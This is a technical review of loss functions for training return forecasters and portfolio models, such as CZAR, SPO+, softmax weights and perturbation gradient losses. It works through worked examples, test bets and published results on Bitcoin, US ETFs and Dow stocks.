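The MSE forecasts were too small by a factor of about 1.7 (0.046/0.027), but enlarging them would not have changed their correlation of 0.046. Performance suffered because the network had learned a worse ordering of the stocks. With about 1,455 test hours, each hourly Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.026, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.052 and 0.170. In theory, a network that fully minimised MSE would order the stocks as well as possible, so the shortfall must come from imperfect training. The shortfall was smaller for DLinear, a simple linear model, which had a correlation of 0.096 when trained with MSE and 0.129 when trained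 with the correlation loss.

Pfeffer and colleagues' argument is strongest when finished forecasts are compared without rescaling. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022) describes a model whose one coefficient is many times too large. Its squared error is worse than that of a constant forecast, but its correlation with the true expected return is unaffected, so it can still time the market profitably. In the paper's tests on the US stock market from 1926 to 2020, most models had worse squared errors than the benchmark, but trading on the forecasts improved the annual Sharpe ratio by up to about 0.47 compared with buying and holding.

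### How CZAR works

CZAR measures returns and forecasts in standard deviations. The standardised return is z = (r - μ)/σ and the standardised forecast is ẑ = (f - μ)/σ, where r is the return, f is the forecast, μ is the average return and σ is the standard deviation of returns. In their experiments, Pfeffer and colleagues set μ to zero and calculate σ from the last 100 returns.

Let Δ be the distance between ẑ and z, and let

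q = 1/(1 + β|z|)

which is 1 when the return is zero and shrinks as the return gets larger. The loss then has two regions:

- **The forecast is too small or has the wrong sign:** (1 - q)·Δ + (α/2)·Δ²
- **The forecast has the right sign but is too large:** q·(α/2)·Δ²

The parameter α sets the strength of the squared penalty, and β sets how quickly the asymmetry grows with the size of the return. Pfeffer and colleagues link β to α by a formula, so the developer has to choose only α. The default is α = 1, which gives β ≈ 31.2. The table shows the loss for missing a positive return by one standard deviation in each direction, by the author's calculation:

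| Actual return z | Forecast one unit too low | Forecast one unit too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 0.005 |

At z = 1, the loss for a forecast of zero is about 95 times the loss for a forecast of 2. The asymmetry disappears at z = 0 because neither direction is right there. Older asymmetric losses, such as the quantile loss, penalise underestimates more than overestimates (or the reverse) regardless of the return. They therefore push every forecast in the same direction, whereas CZAR pushes forecasts up when the return is positive and down when it is negative.

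Unlike MADL and GMADL, CZAR is convex in the forecast, because the slope of the loss never falls as the forecast increases. At z = 1, the slope is negative for forecasts below 1 and climbs to -0.97 as the forecast approaches 1. It jumps to zero at 1, then rises slowly. The jump leaves a kink at the correct value, as in MAE, so CZAR is not smooth everywhere. Pfeffer and colleagues also designed a version without the kink, but it did not improve performance in their preliminary experiments.

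Convexity also limits how well CZAR can discourage zero forecasts. If returns are symmetric around zero given what the forecaster knows, the expected loss is symmetric too. A symmetric convex function is lowest at its centre, so the best CZAR forecast is still zero. CZAR does enlarge weak forecasts. By the author's calculation, when returns follow a bell curve with an expected value of 0.03 standard deviations, the best forecast is 0.03 under MSE and about 0.046 under CZAR. Both forecasts have the same sign, so with unlimited data the two forecasters would make the same trades.

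### The floor for ranking models

To compare models, Pfeffer and colleagues average the logarithm of the loss so that a few huge errors don't dominate. But this gives great weight to quiet periods, when a zero forecast is almost exactly right.

Suppose one model always predicts a return of zero and another always predicts +0.05%. If the return is 0.001%, the first model misses by 0.001 percentage points and the second by 0.049, which is 49 times as much. If the return is 1%, the second model's error is only 5% smaller than the first's. The two differences in absolute error are about the same size, so they nearly cancel in MAE. But if the models are compared by the average logarithm of their absolute errors, the second needs about 76 returns of 1% to make up for one return of 0.001%.

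CZAR therefore adds a floor to the loss, which is largest when the return is zero and shrinks as the return moves away from zero. At the default setting, it raises the loss of a zero forecast to about 2.2 whenever the return is within about 1.3 standard deviations of zero. The floor depends only on the return, so it does not affect the gradient or comparisons of average losses, and it matters only after taking logarithms.

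In simulations with the bell-curve model, a forecaster ranked by the logarithm of CZAR needed a directional accuracy within about 5 percentage points of 50% to match the zero forecast, even at noise levels up to 1.5. When Pfeffer and colleagues made extreme returns more common, this break-even accuracy rose for both CZAR and MSE, but CZAR kept a substantial advantage. The simulated returns were always symmetric, so a forecaster that was usually right about the direction also made money, whereas the test bets separate directional accuracy from profit.

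### CZAR on the test bets

Because the loss is convex, its slope at a forecast of zero determines the sign of the best constant forecast. With μ = 0, the best forecast is positive when

average of (1 - q)·sign(r) + α × average of z

is above zero. The first term is close to the share of rises minus the share of falls, and the second is proportional to the mean return. With the default settings and σ equal to each bet's own standard deviation, the author calculates:

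| | Test bet A | Test bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction term | 0.470 | 0.701 |
| Mean-return term | 0.082 | -0.077 |
| Best forecast | +0.84% | +1% |
| Decision | Buy | Buy (wrong) |

In bet B, the direction term outweighs the mean by nine to one, so CZAR produces the same +1% forecast as MAE and the same losing trade. A much smaller α would fix this. Because β shrinks along with α, 1 - q becomes nearly proportional to the size of the return, and the direction term behaves like the mean return. With β linked to α, the forecaster sells bet B short once α is below about 0.002, but the lowest fixed value that Pfeffer and colleagues tested was 0.005. If the returns follow a symmetric bell-shaped distribution, CZAR gives the right sign at any setting.

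### The test on Bitcoin

Pfeffer and colleagues trained LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, to predict Bitcoin's return over the next 15 minutes or the next hour. For each horizon, they used 20,000 periods for training, with the last 2,000 of these reserved for validation, and tested on the next 2,000. The inputs were simple features such as recent returns, volatility, trading volume and the time of day. They tried 300 hyperparameter combinations for each loss and adjusted the learning rate so that every loss started with steps of similar size.

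They traded on the forecasts with the simple sign rule. In the table, a large move is a return of more than one standard deviation, and "tuned" means the search also chose α.

| Loss | Directional accuracy | Accuracy on large moves | Spread of forecasts relative to returns | Sharpe ratio before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **15 minutes** | | | | |
| MAE | 51.0% | 47.3% | 0.12 | -4.97 |
| MSE | 51.4% | 49.9% | 0.07 | 0.96 |
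| CZAR, α = 1 | 51.4% | 52.7% | 0.15 | 5.08 |
| CZAR, α = 0.01 | 52.2% | 50.1% | 0.36 | -0.95 |
| CZAR, tuned | 52.4% | 56.1% | 0.25 | 7.09 |
| **1 hour** | | | | |
| MAE | 51.8% | 47.3% | 0.11 | -1.09 |
| MSE | 51.7% | 48.5% | 0.10 | 1.29 |
| CZAR, α = 1 | 51.2% | 52.9% | 0.24 | 3.21 |
| CZAR, α = 0.01 | 52.6% | 52.4% | 0.29 | 2.38 |
| CZAR, tuned | 51.9% | 52.0% | 0.35 | 3.00 |

CZAR made the forecasts larger, as intended. Overall directional accuracy differed from that of MSE by no more than the standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Accuracy improved on large moves, where the standard error is about 2 points. Every CZAR model was right on at least half of these moves, while every MAE and MSE model was right on less than half.

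The Sharpe ratios are very high, but their standard errors are also large, about 4 at 15 minutes and 2 at one hour, because the tests lasted only 21 and 83 days. If the strategies' returns have a correlation of 0.5, the tuned CZAR model beat MSE by about 1.5 standard errors at 15 minutes and 0.8 at one hour. CZAR had a higher Sharpe ratio than MSE in 13 of 14 settings, but the seven CZAR models at each horizon traded the same asset over the same period, so this is much weaker evidence than 13 independent wins.

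Trading costs could easily absorb the profit. A Sharpe ratio of 7.09 on 15-minute data means an average profit of about 0.038 standard deviations per period. If Bitcoin's 15-minute returns have a standard deviation of 0.4%, the average profit is about 0.015% per period. At a trading cost of 0.1% per unit, reversing a full position costs 0.2%, so the strategy would lose money if it reversed more often than about once every 13 periods, or three and a quarter hours.

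Part of CZAR's advantage may come from how it scales returns rather than from the shape of the loss. CZAR divides each return by recent volatility, which stops turbulent periods from dominating the training, whereas the MAE and MSE models seem to have learned from unscaled returns. Training with MSE on scaled returns would have shown how much the scaling contributed.

### The loss that chooses the model

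Pfeffer and colleagues used each loss twice, as the Warsaw researchers had done with MADL. They trained the trees on gradients of the loss, and used the logarithm of the same loss on the validation data to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop adding trees.

They tested how much this second use mattered by repeating the 15-minute experiment. They still trained the CZAR models with CZAR gradients, but now chose the hyperparameters and stopping point for every model using the average logarithm of the absolute error. The CZAR forecasts shrank again. Their spread fell from about 0.16–0.40 of the spread of returns to 0.04–0.10, in line with the MAE and MSE models, and their accuracy on large moves dropped to about 50%.

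When all the models shared the same selection rule, those trained on CZAR were about as timid as those trained on MAE or MSE, and no longer had any clear skill on large moves. Pfeffer and colleagues conclude that training with CZAR is necessary but not sufficient. The result supports "not sufficient", but it doesn't show that CZAR training is necessary. It suggests that much of the original gain came from the selection rule. Pfeffer and colleagues did not report training models on MSE and selecting them with CZAR, which would test this.

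The original selection rule was also unusually harsh on the two baselines. The logarithm of a squared error is twice the logarithm of the absolute error, so the MSE and MAE models were both selected by the same criterion, in which a single quiet period can outweigh 76 large moves. Most developers would select an MSE model by its plain MSE, and the experiment doesn't show whether that would have produced the same shrinkage. Selecting by validation profit under the sign rule, much as WaveLSFormer's developers chose their checkpoints, would remove the preference for small forecasts, because the profit doesn't depend on their size.

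### Paying forecasters by their loss

Ranking matters in practice to Pfeffer and Kruijssen, who work for the Allora Foundation. Allora runs a network that combines predictions from independent forecasters and pays them according to a loss. Allora's documentation describes removing one forecaster's prediction and measuring how much the logarithm of the network's loss rises. If the loss favours forecasts near zero, the network pays forecasters for being timid.

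Allora's forum thread *CZAR loss function for returns prediction topics* discusses an earlier version of the formula. It reports that the network often gave too much weight to nearly constant predictions, and announces that CZAR will replace the previous loss for return forecasts. The thread recommends α = 1 for training, because very small values make gradient boosting unstable, and a value near zero for scoring. The ranking tests in the later paper use α = 1.

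At that setting, the wrong forecaster can score better when returns are skewed. On test bet B, a forecaster who always predicts +1% gets a better average score than one who predicts the true mean of -0.3%, with or without the logarithm (the author's calculation). A network could avoid this by rescaling each forecaster's predictions to fit their past record and then scoring them by MSE. A skilled forecaster with the wrong scale would still beat a constant zero, and on bet B the true mean would score best.

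## SPO+, a loss for choosing among several assets

CZAR and the losses before it mostly train a forecaster to trade one asset. An investor choosing among several assets has to compare them, and often uses an optimiser, a program that takes the forecast returns and finds the best portfolio the investor's rules allow.

Suppose the forecasts for three funds are 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.1%, and the investor can't borrow or sell short. The optimiser puts all the money into the second fund, as it would for any forecasts that rank that fund first. The allowed portfolios form a triangle with a single-fund portfolio at each corner, and the optimiser's choice switches corners when a different fund becomes the top-ranked one. Profit is therefore still a step function of the forecasts, now in several dimensions.

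Write r̂ for the list of forecasts, r for the returns that follow, w for the portfolio weights and r·w for the portfolio's return. Let w*(r̂) be the portfolio the optimiser picks when given r̂. Measured against an investor who knew the returns in advance, the regret is

r·w*(r) - r·w*(r̂)

If the three funds return 1%, 0.6% and -0.5%, the best portfolio earns 1%, the chosen one earns 0.6% and the regret is 0.4%.

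Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed a convex surrogate for this regret, which they call SPO+. They write it for costs to be minimised. For returns to be maximised, it is

max over w of (2r̂ - r)·w - 2r̂·w*(r) + r·w*(r)

### Why the formula works

SPO+ is never smaller than the regret. The maximum in the first term is at least as large as the value at w*(r̂), the portfolio the optimiser picks. Substituting that portfolio for the maximum gives the regret plus 2(r̂·w*(r̂) - r̂·w*(r)). This extra amount can't be negative because w*(r̂) is the best portfolio under the forecasts r̂.

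It is also convex in r̂. For any fixed w, the first term is linear in r̂, and the maximum of linear functions is convex. The second term is linear, and the third doesn't contain r̂.

Doubling every forecast changes no decision, so the regret can be written exactly with a large multiplier α on the forecasts. In SPO+, Elmachtoub and Grigas fix α at 2, which makes the size of the forecasts matter. For symmetric returns, the best forecast is 2/α times the mean return (the author's working), so it equals the mean only when α is 2.

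When the investor has to be fully invested and can't sell short, the formula has a simpler reading. Compare the fund that did best with each of the others. The loss is the largest value of

actual lead - 2 × forecast lead

or zero if no value is positive. In the example, the first fund beat the third by 1.5 points and its forecast was only 0.1 points higher, so the loss is 1.5 - 0.2 = 1.3. It falls to zero once the winner's forecast lead over every other fund is at least half its actual lead.

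The slope of the loss with respect to the forecasts is

2(w*(2r̂ - r) - w*(r))

so each training example needs one call to the optimiser with the altered forecasts 2r̂ - r. Here these are -0.6, 0 and 0.7, and the optimiser picks the third fund. Gradient descent therefore raises the forecast for the first fund and lowers the one for the third. It leaves the second alone, although the second is the fund the investor wrongly bought. The decision is still correct once the first forecast has risen by slightly more than 0.1 points, and the loss reaches zero at 0.325.

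SPO+ is convex, but it isn't smooth because the portfolio w*(2r̂ - r) also jumps between corners. The slope changes abruptly at each jump, so the loss consists of flat faces that meet at edges. At an edge, a program can use the slope of either face, called a subgradient. Elmachtoub and Grigas train this way with steps that shrink over time. If the rules cap the portfolio's variance instead, the allowed set has a curved boundary and the optimiser's choice moves gradually along it, which removes many of the kinks.

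### The two test bets

With one asset and positions from -1 to +1, the best position in hindsight is sign(r), and the maximum in the first term is |2r̂ - r|. The loss becomes

2·max(0, |r| - 2r̂·sign(r))

This is a hinge that is zero when the forecast has the right sign and is at least half the size of the return. Elmachtoub and Grigas point out that if every return is +1 or -1, it is the ordinary hinge loss apart from scale.

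The hinge has a slope of 4 in size wherever it isn't zero, whatever the return. A 12% fall and a 1% rise pull on the forecast equally hard, and the size of the return only determines how far the pull reaches. The return-weighted hinge loss from econometrics works the other way round, with a pull proportional to |r|. By the author's calculation, for forecasts between -1.25% and +0.5%:

| | Test bet A | Test bet B |
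|---|---|---|
| Upward pull from rises | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Downward pull from falls | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Best constant forecast | +0.5% | +0.5% |
| Decision | Buy (right) | Buy (wrong) |

So for a single asset, a forecaster that minimises expected SPO+ buys whenever rises are more common than falls. The loss rewards directional accuracy, even though it is built from regret and meant to improve decisions. The same happens when an investor who can't sell short chooses between bet B and cash. Bet B beats cash nine times out of ten, so minimising expected SPO+ leads the investor to put everything into bet B.

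### The symmetry condition

For continuous returns, the two pulls balance at the forecast f for which a return is as likely to be below 2f as above zero. If returns are symmetric around their mean, this forecast equals the mean, because zero and twice the mean are equally far from it on opposite sides, and so the forecast has the right sign.

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove the general version for several assets. SPO+ is Fisher consistent, with the mean as its only minimiser, if four conditions hold: (1) the returns have a density above zero everywhere, (2) their joint distribution is symmetric around the mean, (3) only one portfolio is best for the mean returns, and (4) more than one portfolio is allowed. The bets violate the first two conditions. Real markets probably do too, since joint symmetry requires that a crash in all assets be no more likely than an equally large joint rally.

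Neither of the first two conditions is enough alone. In one of their counterexamples, translated into returns, two assets return either 2 and -1 or 0 and 1, with equal probability. This distribution is symmetric but not continuous. The first asset has a mean return of 1 and the second a mean of 0, so the investor should buy the first. But forecasts of 0.25 and 0.5, which lead the investor to buy the second, have an expected SPO+ loss of 2, the same as forecasting the true means.

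*Risk Guarantees for End-to-End Prediction and Optimization Processes* (2020) notes that MSE needs no such conditions. It also proves that when a convex surrogate is Fisher consistent, bringing its expected value close enough to the minimum also brings the expected regret close to its minimum. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, quantify this relationship for SPO+ and find much stronger guarantees when the allowed set has a suitably curved boundary. *Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method with Dependent Data* (2024) extends the analysis to series in which each period depends on earlier ones, again for continuous, symmetric distributions.

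### What noise does to SPO+

If SPO+ and MSE are both minimized by forecasting the mean, SPO+ can only help a forecaster that can't represent the mean, such as the straight line fitted to five values of x. Without noise, SPO+ corrects that line's mistake. The line -0.5 + 0.75x has an SPO+ loss of zero and makes all five decisions correctly.

With bell-shaped noise added to the returns, at a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the expected SPO+ loss at each x is, by the author's calculation, almost exactly a constant plus a multiple of (f - mean)². The noise smooths the hinge into nearly squared error. The best line under SPO+ is therefore nearly the least-squares line and leads to the same wrong decision at x = 1. In a noisy enough market with symmetric returns, a developer with one asset gains almost nothing by switching from MSE to SPO+.

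This also affects how much to read into Elmachtoub and Grigas's portfolio simulations. They generated returns for 50 assets from five features and trained linear forecasters on 100 or 1,000 examples, with a cap on portfolio variance. SPO+ did better than squared and absolute error when the true relation was strongly curved, and about as well when it was nearly linear. But the simulated returns are very easy to predict. In the linear case, a perfect forecaster's predictions would have a correlation with returns of roughly 0.96 at the lower noise level and 0.86 at the higher one (the author's estimate from their formulas). The best networks of Merchant and colleagues reached a correlation of about 0.03 on US shares.

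### A test on US exchange-traded funds

In *Smart Predict-then-Optimize Paradigm for Portfolio Optimization in Real Markets*, Wang and Hasuike (2026) tested SPO+ on daily data for US exchange-traded funds from 2015 to the start of 2025. At each monthly rebalance, they trained a new linear forecaster on nine months of data and used the next three months to choose its settings. The inputs were standard indicators of price trend, momentum, volatility and trading volume.

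The basic version picks the portfolio with the highest forecast return. In a second version, the optimiser also subtracts a fee of 0.5% of the total change in weights, and a third adds a penalty on squared weights to spread the money out. Two "robust" versions perturb the forecasts by up to 1% or 10% of their size and train on the worst case. The backtest charged the 0.5% fee to every strategy, including those trained without it.

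As printed, the paper's SPO+ formula lacks the term -2r̂·w*(r) and has the wrong sign on its last term. For a fully invested portfolio, a forecaster could lower this loss without limit by reducing all its forecasts together. Wang and Hasuike probably trained on the correct loss, though, because they used PyEPO, a software library that implements SPO+.

| Strategy | 2016–2024: return | Sharpe | 2020: return | Sharpe | 2024: return | Sharpe |
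|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO+ | 14.1% | 0.79 | 35.5% | 1.13 | 36.0% | 2.12 |
| SPO+ with fee | 10.5% | 0.72 | 46.9% | 2.17 | 7.7% | 0.75 |
| SPO+ with fee and weight penalty | 7.7% | 0.55 | -3.5% | -0.05 | 14.9% | 1.16 |
| Robust SPO+, 1% | 9.7% | 0.69 | 17.8% | 1.18 | 10.0% | 1.02 |
| Robust SPO+, 10% | 8.1% | 0.60 | 46.9% | 2.17 | 9.4% | 0.90 |
| MSE forecasts | 9.0% | 0.66 | 20.6% | 0.80 | 15.1% | 1.70 |
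| Softmax, average return | 4.1% | 0.36 | -6.7% | -0.29 | 10.7% | 0.91 |
| Softmax, Sharpe ratio | 1.3% | 0.17 | -4.7% | -0.21 | 8.8% | 0.76 |
| Highest past Sharpe ratio | 7.1% | 0.57 | 12.4% | 1.18 | 22.3% | 1.79 |

The cleanest comparison is between basic SPO+, in the first row, and the MSE strategy, because they differ mainly in the loss. Both use a linear forecaster and pick the asset with the highest forecast return. Wang and Hasuike call the MSE strategy "Markowitz", after the founder of portfolio theory, but it contains no risk term.

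SPO+ earned about five percentage points more per year than MSE, with a volatility of 19.1% against 14.8%. The Sharpe ratios differ by only 0.13. Over nine years, the standard error of that difference is about 0.33 if the two strategies' returns have a correlation of 0.5, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The advantage of SPO+ is also concentrated in 2020 and 2024. Without those years, SPO+ earned about 8.5% a year and MSE about 6.6%, by the author's calculation.

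Wang and Hasuike conclude that decision-focused training consistently improves on MSE, but the results in their table are more mixed. Two of the five SPO+ versions had a lower Sharpe ratio than MSE over the full period, and four of the five did in 2024, when markets rose. In 2020, basic SPO+ did slightly worse than the portfolio with the highest past Sharpe ratio, which needs no forecaster.

The fee version and the 10% robust version had the best results of 2020, and their reported measures are all identical. Wang and Hasuike explain that both models made highly similar decisions under market stress. That is plausible, but it means the two rows amount to one result, based on twelve monthly choices.

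### The softmax alternative

The two softmax strategies replace the optimiser with a formula that is smooth everywhere. A network gives each asset a score f, and the asset's weight is

e^f / (sum of e^f over all assets)

Softmax weights are positive, add up to 1, and change gradually with the scores. Zhang and colleagues used them to divide money among their four indices. With two assets, the difference between the weights is tanh of half the difference between the scores, so softmax extends the tanh position to several assets.

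If the loss is the negative of the portfolio's return, the gradient for each score is

-(weight) × (asset's return - portfolio's return)

Skewed returns do not harm softmax, just as they do not harm tanh. When the options are bet B and cash, a softmax forecaster that can only output constants correctly moves towards cash, while SPO+ gets this case wrong. Like tanh, softmax still has a problem with saturation, which affects assets whose weight is close to zero.

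Softmax nevertheless came last in the ETF test, on both losses. Wang and Hasuike suggest that neural networks are unstable on noisy financial data. Their softmax model had an extra network with 32 hidden units, while SPO+ had only a linear forecaster, so the two methods differed in both model and loss.

The softmax network may also have been undertrained. Nine months contain about 189 trading days, or three batches of 63, and the models made 20 to 40 passes through the data. If each day was one training example, that is only 60 to 120 updates. A softmax network with so little training often splits the portfolio almost equally, whereas an optimiser makes large bets based on a forecaster's ranking even when the forecaster is poorly trained.

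### Inflated forecasts and high turnover

SPO+ forecasts can be far from realistic returns. In a follow-up paper, *Decision-Induced Ranking Explains Prediction Inflation and Excessive Turnover in SPO-Based Portfolio Optimization*, Wang and Hasuike (2026) found that monthly SPO+ forecasts varied much more than actual returns or forecasts from models trained with MSE. They argue that the forecaster enlarges the differences between assets when this improves the decision.

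The SPO+ loss is zero once the winning asset's forecast leads the others by enough, and it stays zero as the lead grows. A model with enough parameters to pick the winner on nearly every training day can therefore scale up its forecasts freely, whereas MSE would penalise the overshoot. This problem comes from limited data, since by the theorem the best forecast is the mean when data is unlimited and returns are symmetric.

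The follow-up used an optimiser that maximises forecast return minus a risk penalty and a trading fee. In the best portfolio, all held assets have the same adjusted score (forecast minus marginal contribution to risk and to the fee), and no other asset scores higher. With a fee of 0.5% on each sale and purchase and no risk penalty, the optimiser switches assets only if the new asset's forecast exceeds the old one's by more than one percentage point, and inflated forecasts easily produce gaps that large.

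Wang and Hasuike tested this from 2020 to 2026 on the stocks in the Dow Jones index and on two groups of funds. They also tried three remedies: clipping forecasts at ±10%, rescaling them to that range, and moving only a tenth of the way to the optimiser's portfolio each month. These are the results at their lowest risk aversion:

| Strategy | Dow stocks: Sharpe | Dow stocks: monthly turnover | Eight funds: Sharpe | Ten funds: Sharpe |
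|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO+ | -0.01 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| SPO+, a tenth of the way | 0.64 | 10% | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| SPO+, rescaled, a tenth of the way | 0.80 | 9% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MSE forecasts | 0.10 | 93% | -0.20 | 0.38 |
| Historical averages | 0.54 | 22% | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The paper attributes the turnover to SPO+, but MSE forecasts, which were not inflated, led to almost as much (93% on Dow stocks). Rescaling the forecasts alone also barely reduced turnover. The more likely cause is that both strategies retrain the forecaster every month on little data and use an optimiser that bets heavily on the top-ranked assets.

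If turnover measures the share of the portfolio replaced, a turnover of 96% a month costs about 11% a year at these fees. SPO+ beat MSE on only one of the three groups, and historical averages beat both on all three. However, at a higher risk aversion of 10, SPO+ beat historical averages on the eight funds, with a ratio of 0.43 against 0.28. With six years of data, each ratio has a standard error of about 0.4.

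Moving a tenth of the way each month helped a lot, but the improvement may have little to do with SPO+. The portfolio starts from equal weights and becomes an average of many months' choices, so it is far more diversified. Wang and Hasuike did not apply the same rule to MSE forecasts or include an equally weighted portfolio for comparison, which would have shown how much diversification contributed.

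### Forecasts that are biased on purpose

Errors in expected returns damage optimised portfolios far more than errors in covariances (which measure how assets move together), according to the research that Fonseca (2026) reviews in *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio*.

Lee, Bae and Jeon (2024), in *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, studied what decision training does to these forecasts. A mean-variance investor maximises r̂·w - λw'Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix and λ is the aversion to risk. With no limits on the weights, the best portfolio is Σ⁻¹r̂/(2λ). It moves smoothly with the forecasts, so training can use the regret directly, without SPO+. If the true expected returns are μ, gradient descent moves the forecasts in the direction

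Σ⁻¹(μ - r̂)/(2λ)

Under MSE the direction is μ - r̂, the vector of forecast errors. Decision training multiplies these errors by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which mixes the errors of different assets.

Suppose an investor trades two assets with equal volatility and a correlation of 0.9. If both forecasts are too high by the same amount, the investor holds somewhat too much of both. If one is too high and the other too low by that amount, buying one and selling the other looks like a nearly riskless profit, so the investor takes a very large position. By the author's calculation, errors in opposite directions cause 19 times as much regret as errors in the same direction, although the squared error is the same. The mixing also changes forecasts that were right. If the first forecast is too low and the second is right, training raises the first and lowers the second by 0.9 times as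 much.

Lee and colleagues argue that this mechanism leads to deliberate biases, with forecasts too high for the assets in the portfolio and too low for the rest, and call these biases "features, not flaws". However, the formula alone doesn't imply a lasting bias. Without limits on the weights, the regret equals (μ - r̂)'Σ⁻¹(μ - r̂)/(4λ), a weighted squared error whose minimum is still at r̂ = μ. Training on this regret will deliberately bias a forecaster that is too simple to reach μ, by allowing errors where they add little regret, but it gives a flexible forecaster no reason to be biased.

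In their experiments, however, Lee and colleagues limited the weights and did not let the investor sell short. They trained a four-layer network on daily returns of Dow and S&P 100 stocks from 2010 to 2024. Once the optimiser has put everything into one stock, the regret is flat again, so training on it does not correct an exaggerated forecast. With pure decision training, the forecasts for the stocks with the largest weights were too high by 0.5 to 1.5 throughout the test. If returns were fractions, that is an error of 50 to 150 percentage points for a single day.

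The decision-trained network's portfolios were just as extreme, with exactly one stock at every level of risk aversion. The MSE network held between 1.4 and 4.0 stocks on average, and more as risk aversion rose. The decision-trained network's concentration looks more like a failure to learn the investor's objective than a sign that concentration is optimal, which is how Lee and colleagues read it. At λ = 5, a stock with a daily volatility of 2% carries a risk penalty of 0.2% a day, more than almost any stock can be expected to earn. The stable pattern of biases also suggests that the network mostly chose from the same few stocks.

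A mixture of regret and MSE did better than either in most settings. At λ = 1, the Sharpe ratios were:

| Weight on regret | Dow stocks | S&P 100 stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (MSE only) | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.26 |
| 0.75 | 1.31 | 0.80 |
| 1 (regret only) | 0.76 | 0.95 |

Across all levels of risk aversion, 27 of the 32 networks with some weight on regret had a higher Sharpe ratio than the matching MSE network. As in the CZAR test, these results are far from independent. The reported returns and final wealth mostly suggest a test period of about two years, so the standard error of each Sharpe ratio would be about 0.7.

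A mixture still makes sense because the MSE part keeps forecasts near realistic values when the regret is flat. Lee and colleagues leave open whether a squared error weighted by the covariances would work as well. Without limits on the weights, it would be the same loss. With limits, it would still have a slope where the regret is flat.

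## When training for the decision beats training for accuracy

SPO+ is convex, but it can stay far from the true regret when the forecaster is too simple to forecast the mean. *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* (Gupta and Huang, 2024) proposes perturbation gradient (PG) losses, which approach the true decision loss as the amount of data grows but are not convex.

### Profit as a slope

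Let M(f) be the profit that the optimiser expects from the portfolio it picks under forecasts f. Now add a small multiple h of the actual returns r to the forecasts. If h is small enough, the optimiser keeps the same portfolio, so the profit it expects rises by h times what that portfolio really earns. Actual profit is therefore the slope of M in the direction r, and two values of M are enough to estimate it:

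- **Backward difference:** (M(f) - M(f - h·r))/h
- **Central difference:** (M(f + h·r) - M(f - h·r))/(2h)

The PG loss is the negative of either estimate.

The three funds from the previous section have forecasts of 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.1% and returns of 1%, 0.6% and -0.5%. With a step of h = 0.1, the optimiser picks the second fund under all the altered forecasts, so both estimates equal the actual profit of 0.6% and both have zero gradient. With h = 0.5, the optimiser switches to the first fund when the forecasts move towards the returns and to the third when they move away. The central estimate falls to 0.35%, which is less accurate, but it now has a nonzero gradient, and gradient descent raises the first fund's forecast and lowers the third's.

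Because M is convex, the backward difference never overstates the profit, while the forward difference, (M(f + h·r) - M(f))/h, never understates it. This is a serious fault in the forward difference, because with one asset it assigns a profit of |r| to a forecast of zero every day, as if the trader always guessed right. Gupta and Huang suggest that this overstatement may explain the poor results of an older method based on the forward difference.

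### The ramp for a single asset

With one asset and positions from -1 to +1, the optimiser takes a full position in the direction of the forecast f. The predicted profit is |f|, so M(f) = |f|.

The central estimate is then the return r times a position that rises linearly from -1 to +1 as the forecast f goes from -h·|r| to +h·|r|. With h = 0.1 and a return of 2%, the position rises between forecasts of -0.2% and +0.2%. The backward estimate goes from a full loss at f = 0 to a full profit at f = h·r, so its ramp is half as wide and lies on only one side of zero.

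The return therefore sits inside the curve, as it does in GMADL, and skewed returns can mislead the central version. By the author's calculation, the best constant forecasts are:

| | Test bet A | Test bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Central difference | h × 1% (buy) | h × 1% (buy, wrong) |
| Backward difference | h × 1% or more (buy) | -h × 12% or less (sell short) |

At a forecast of h × 1%, the central estimate counts the whole gain from a 1% rise but only one percentage point of the loss from a 12% fall. Shrinking h doesn't help, because the best forecast shrinks with it.

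The backward version gets both bets right, but its loss is highest near f = 0, so gradient descent moves the forecast away from zero on whichever side it starts. Gupta and Huang started their PG training from the SPO+ solution. On bet B that solution is +0.5%, and a constant forecaster that starts there never switches to selling.

For weak signals with bell-shaped noise, the central version of the PG loss is nearly the same as the earlier tanh loss. If σ is the standard deviation of returns, the expected estimate is nearly the mean return times an S-shaped position, about as steep at zero as tanh(γf) with γ = 0.8/(hσ) (the author's working). A developer with one asset therefore gains little over the tanh loss. PG losses are useful mainly because they work with any optimiser that maximises a linear objective, including one with complicated constraints.

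### A guarantee for models that are too simple

Most guarantees for surrogates assume that the model class contains the true relation. Gupta and Huang prove one without that assumption. They show that excess regret, the profit lost relative to the best forecaster in the class, goes to zero as the number of examples n grows. If the allowed portfolios form a shape with a finite number of corners, the excess regret is at most of order 1/√n. For other shapes and a linear forecaster, the bound is of order n^(-1/4).

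The step h has to shrink at the same rate as the bound. In Horowitz's estimator, a narrower curve reduced bias but added noise. In Gupta and Huang's bounds, a smaller h reduces the bias without making the average loss noisier. But a smaller h also makes the gradient larger and nonzero less often, which hampers training, so they recommend the largest h that doesn't slow the convergence.

Ten years of daily data give 1/√n = 0.02. If forecasts vary 3% as much as returns, as they should when the correlation is 0.03, about 37% of days lie on the central ramp at h = 0.02. At h = 0.001 only 2% do. (Both figures are the author's and assume bell curves.)

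The guarantee has conditions that matter in trading:

- Returns are bounded.
- Given the return, the forecasts are spread out smoothly, with one limit on how sharply their density can change for every forecaster in the class.
- Training finds the true minimum of a loss that can have many local ones.

A constant forecaster violates the smoothness condition, so bet B doesn't contradict the theorem. A class of forecasters that can shrink their outputs towards zero without limit also violates the condition. Gupta and Huang note that the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

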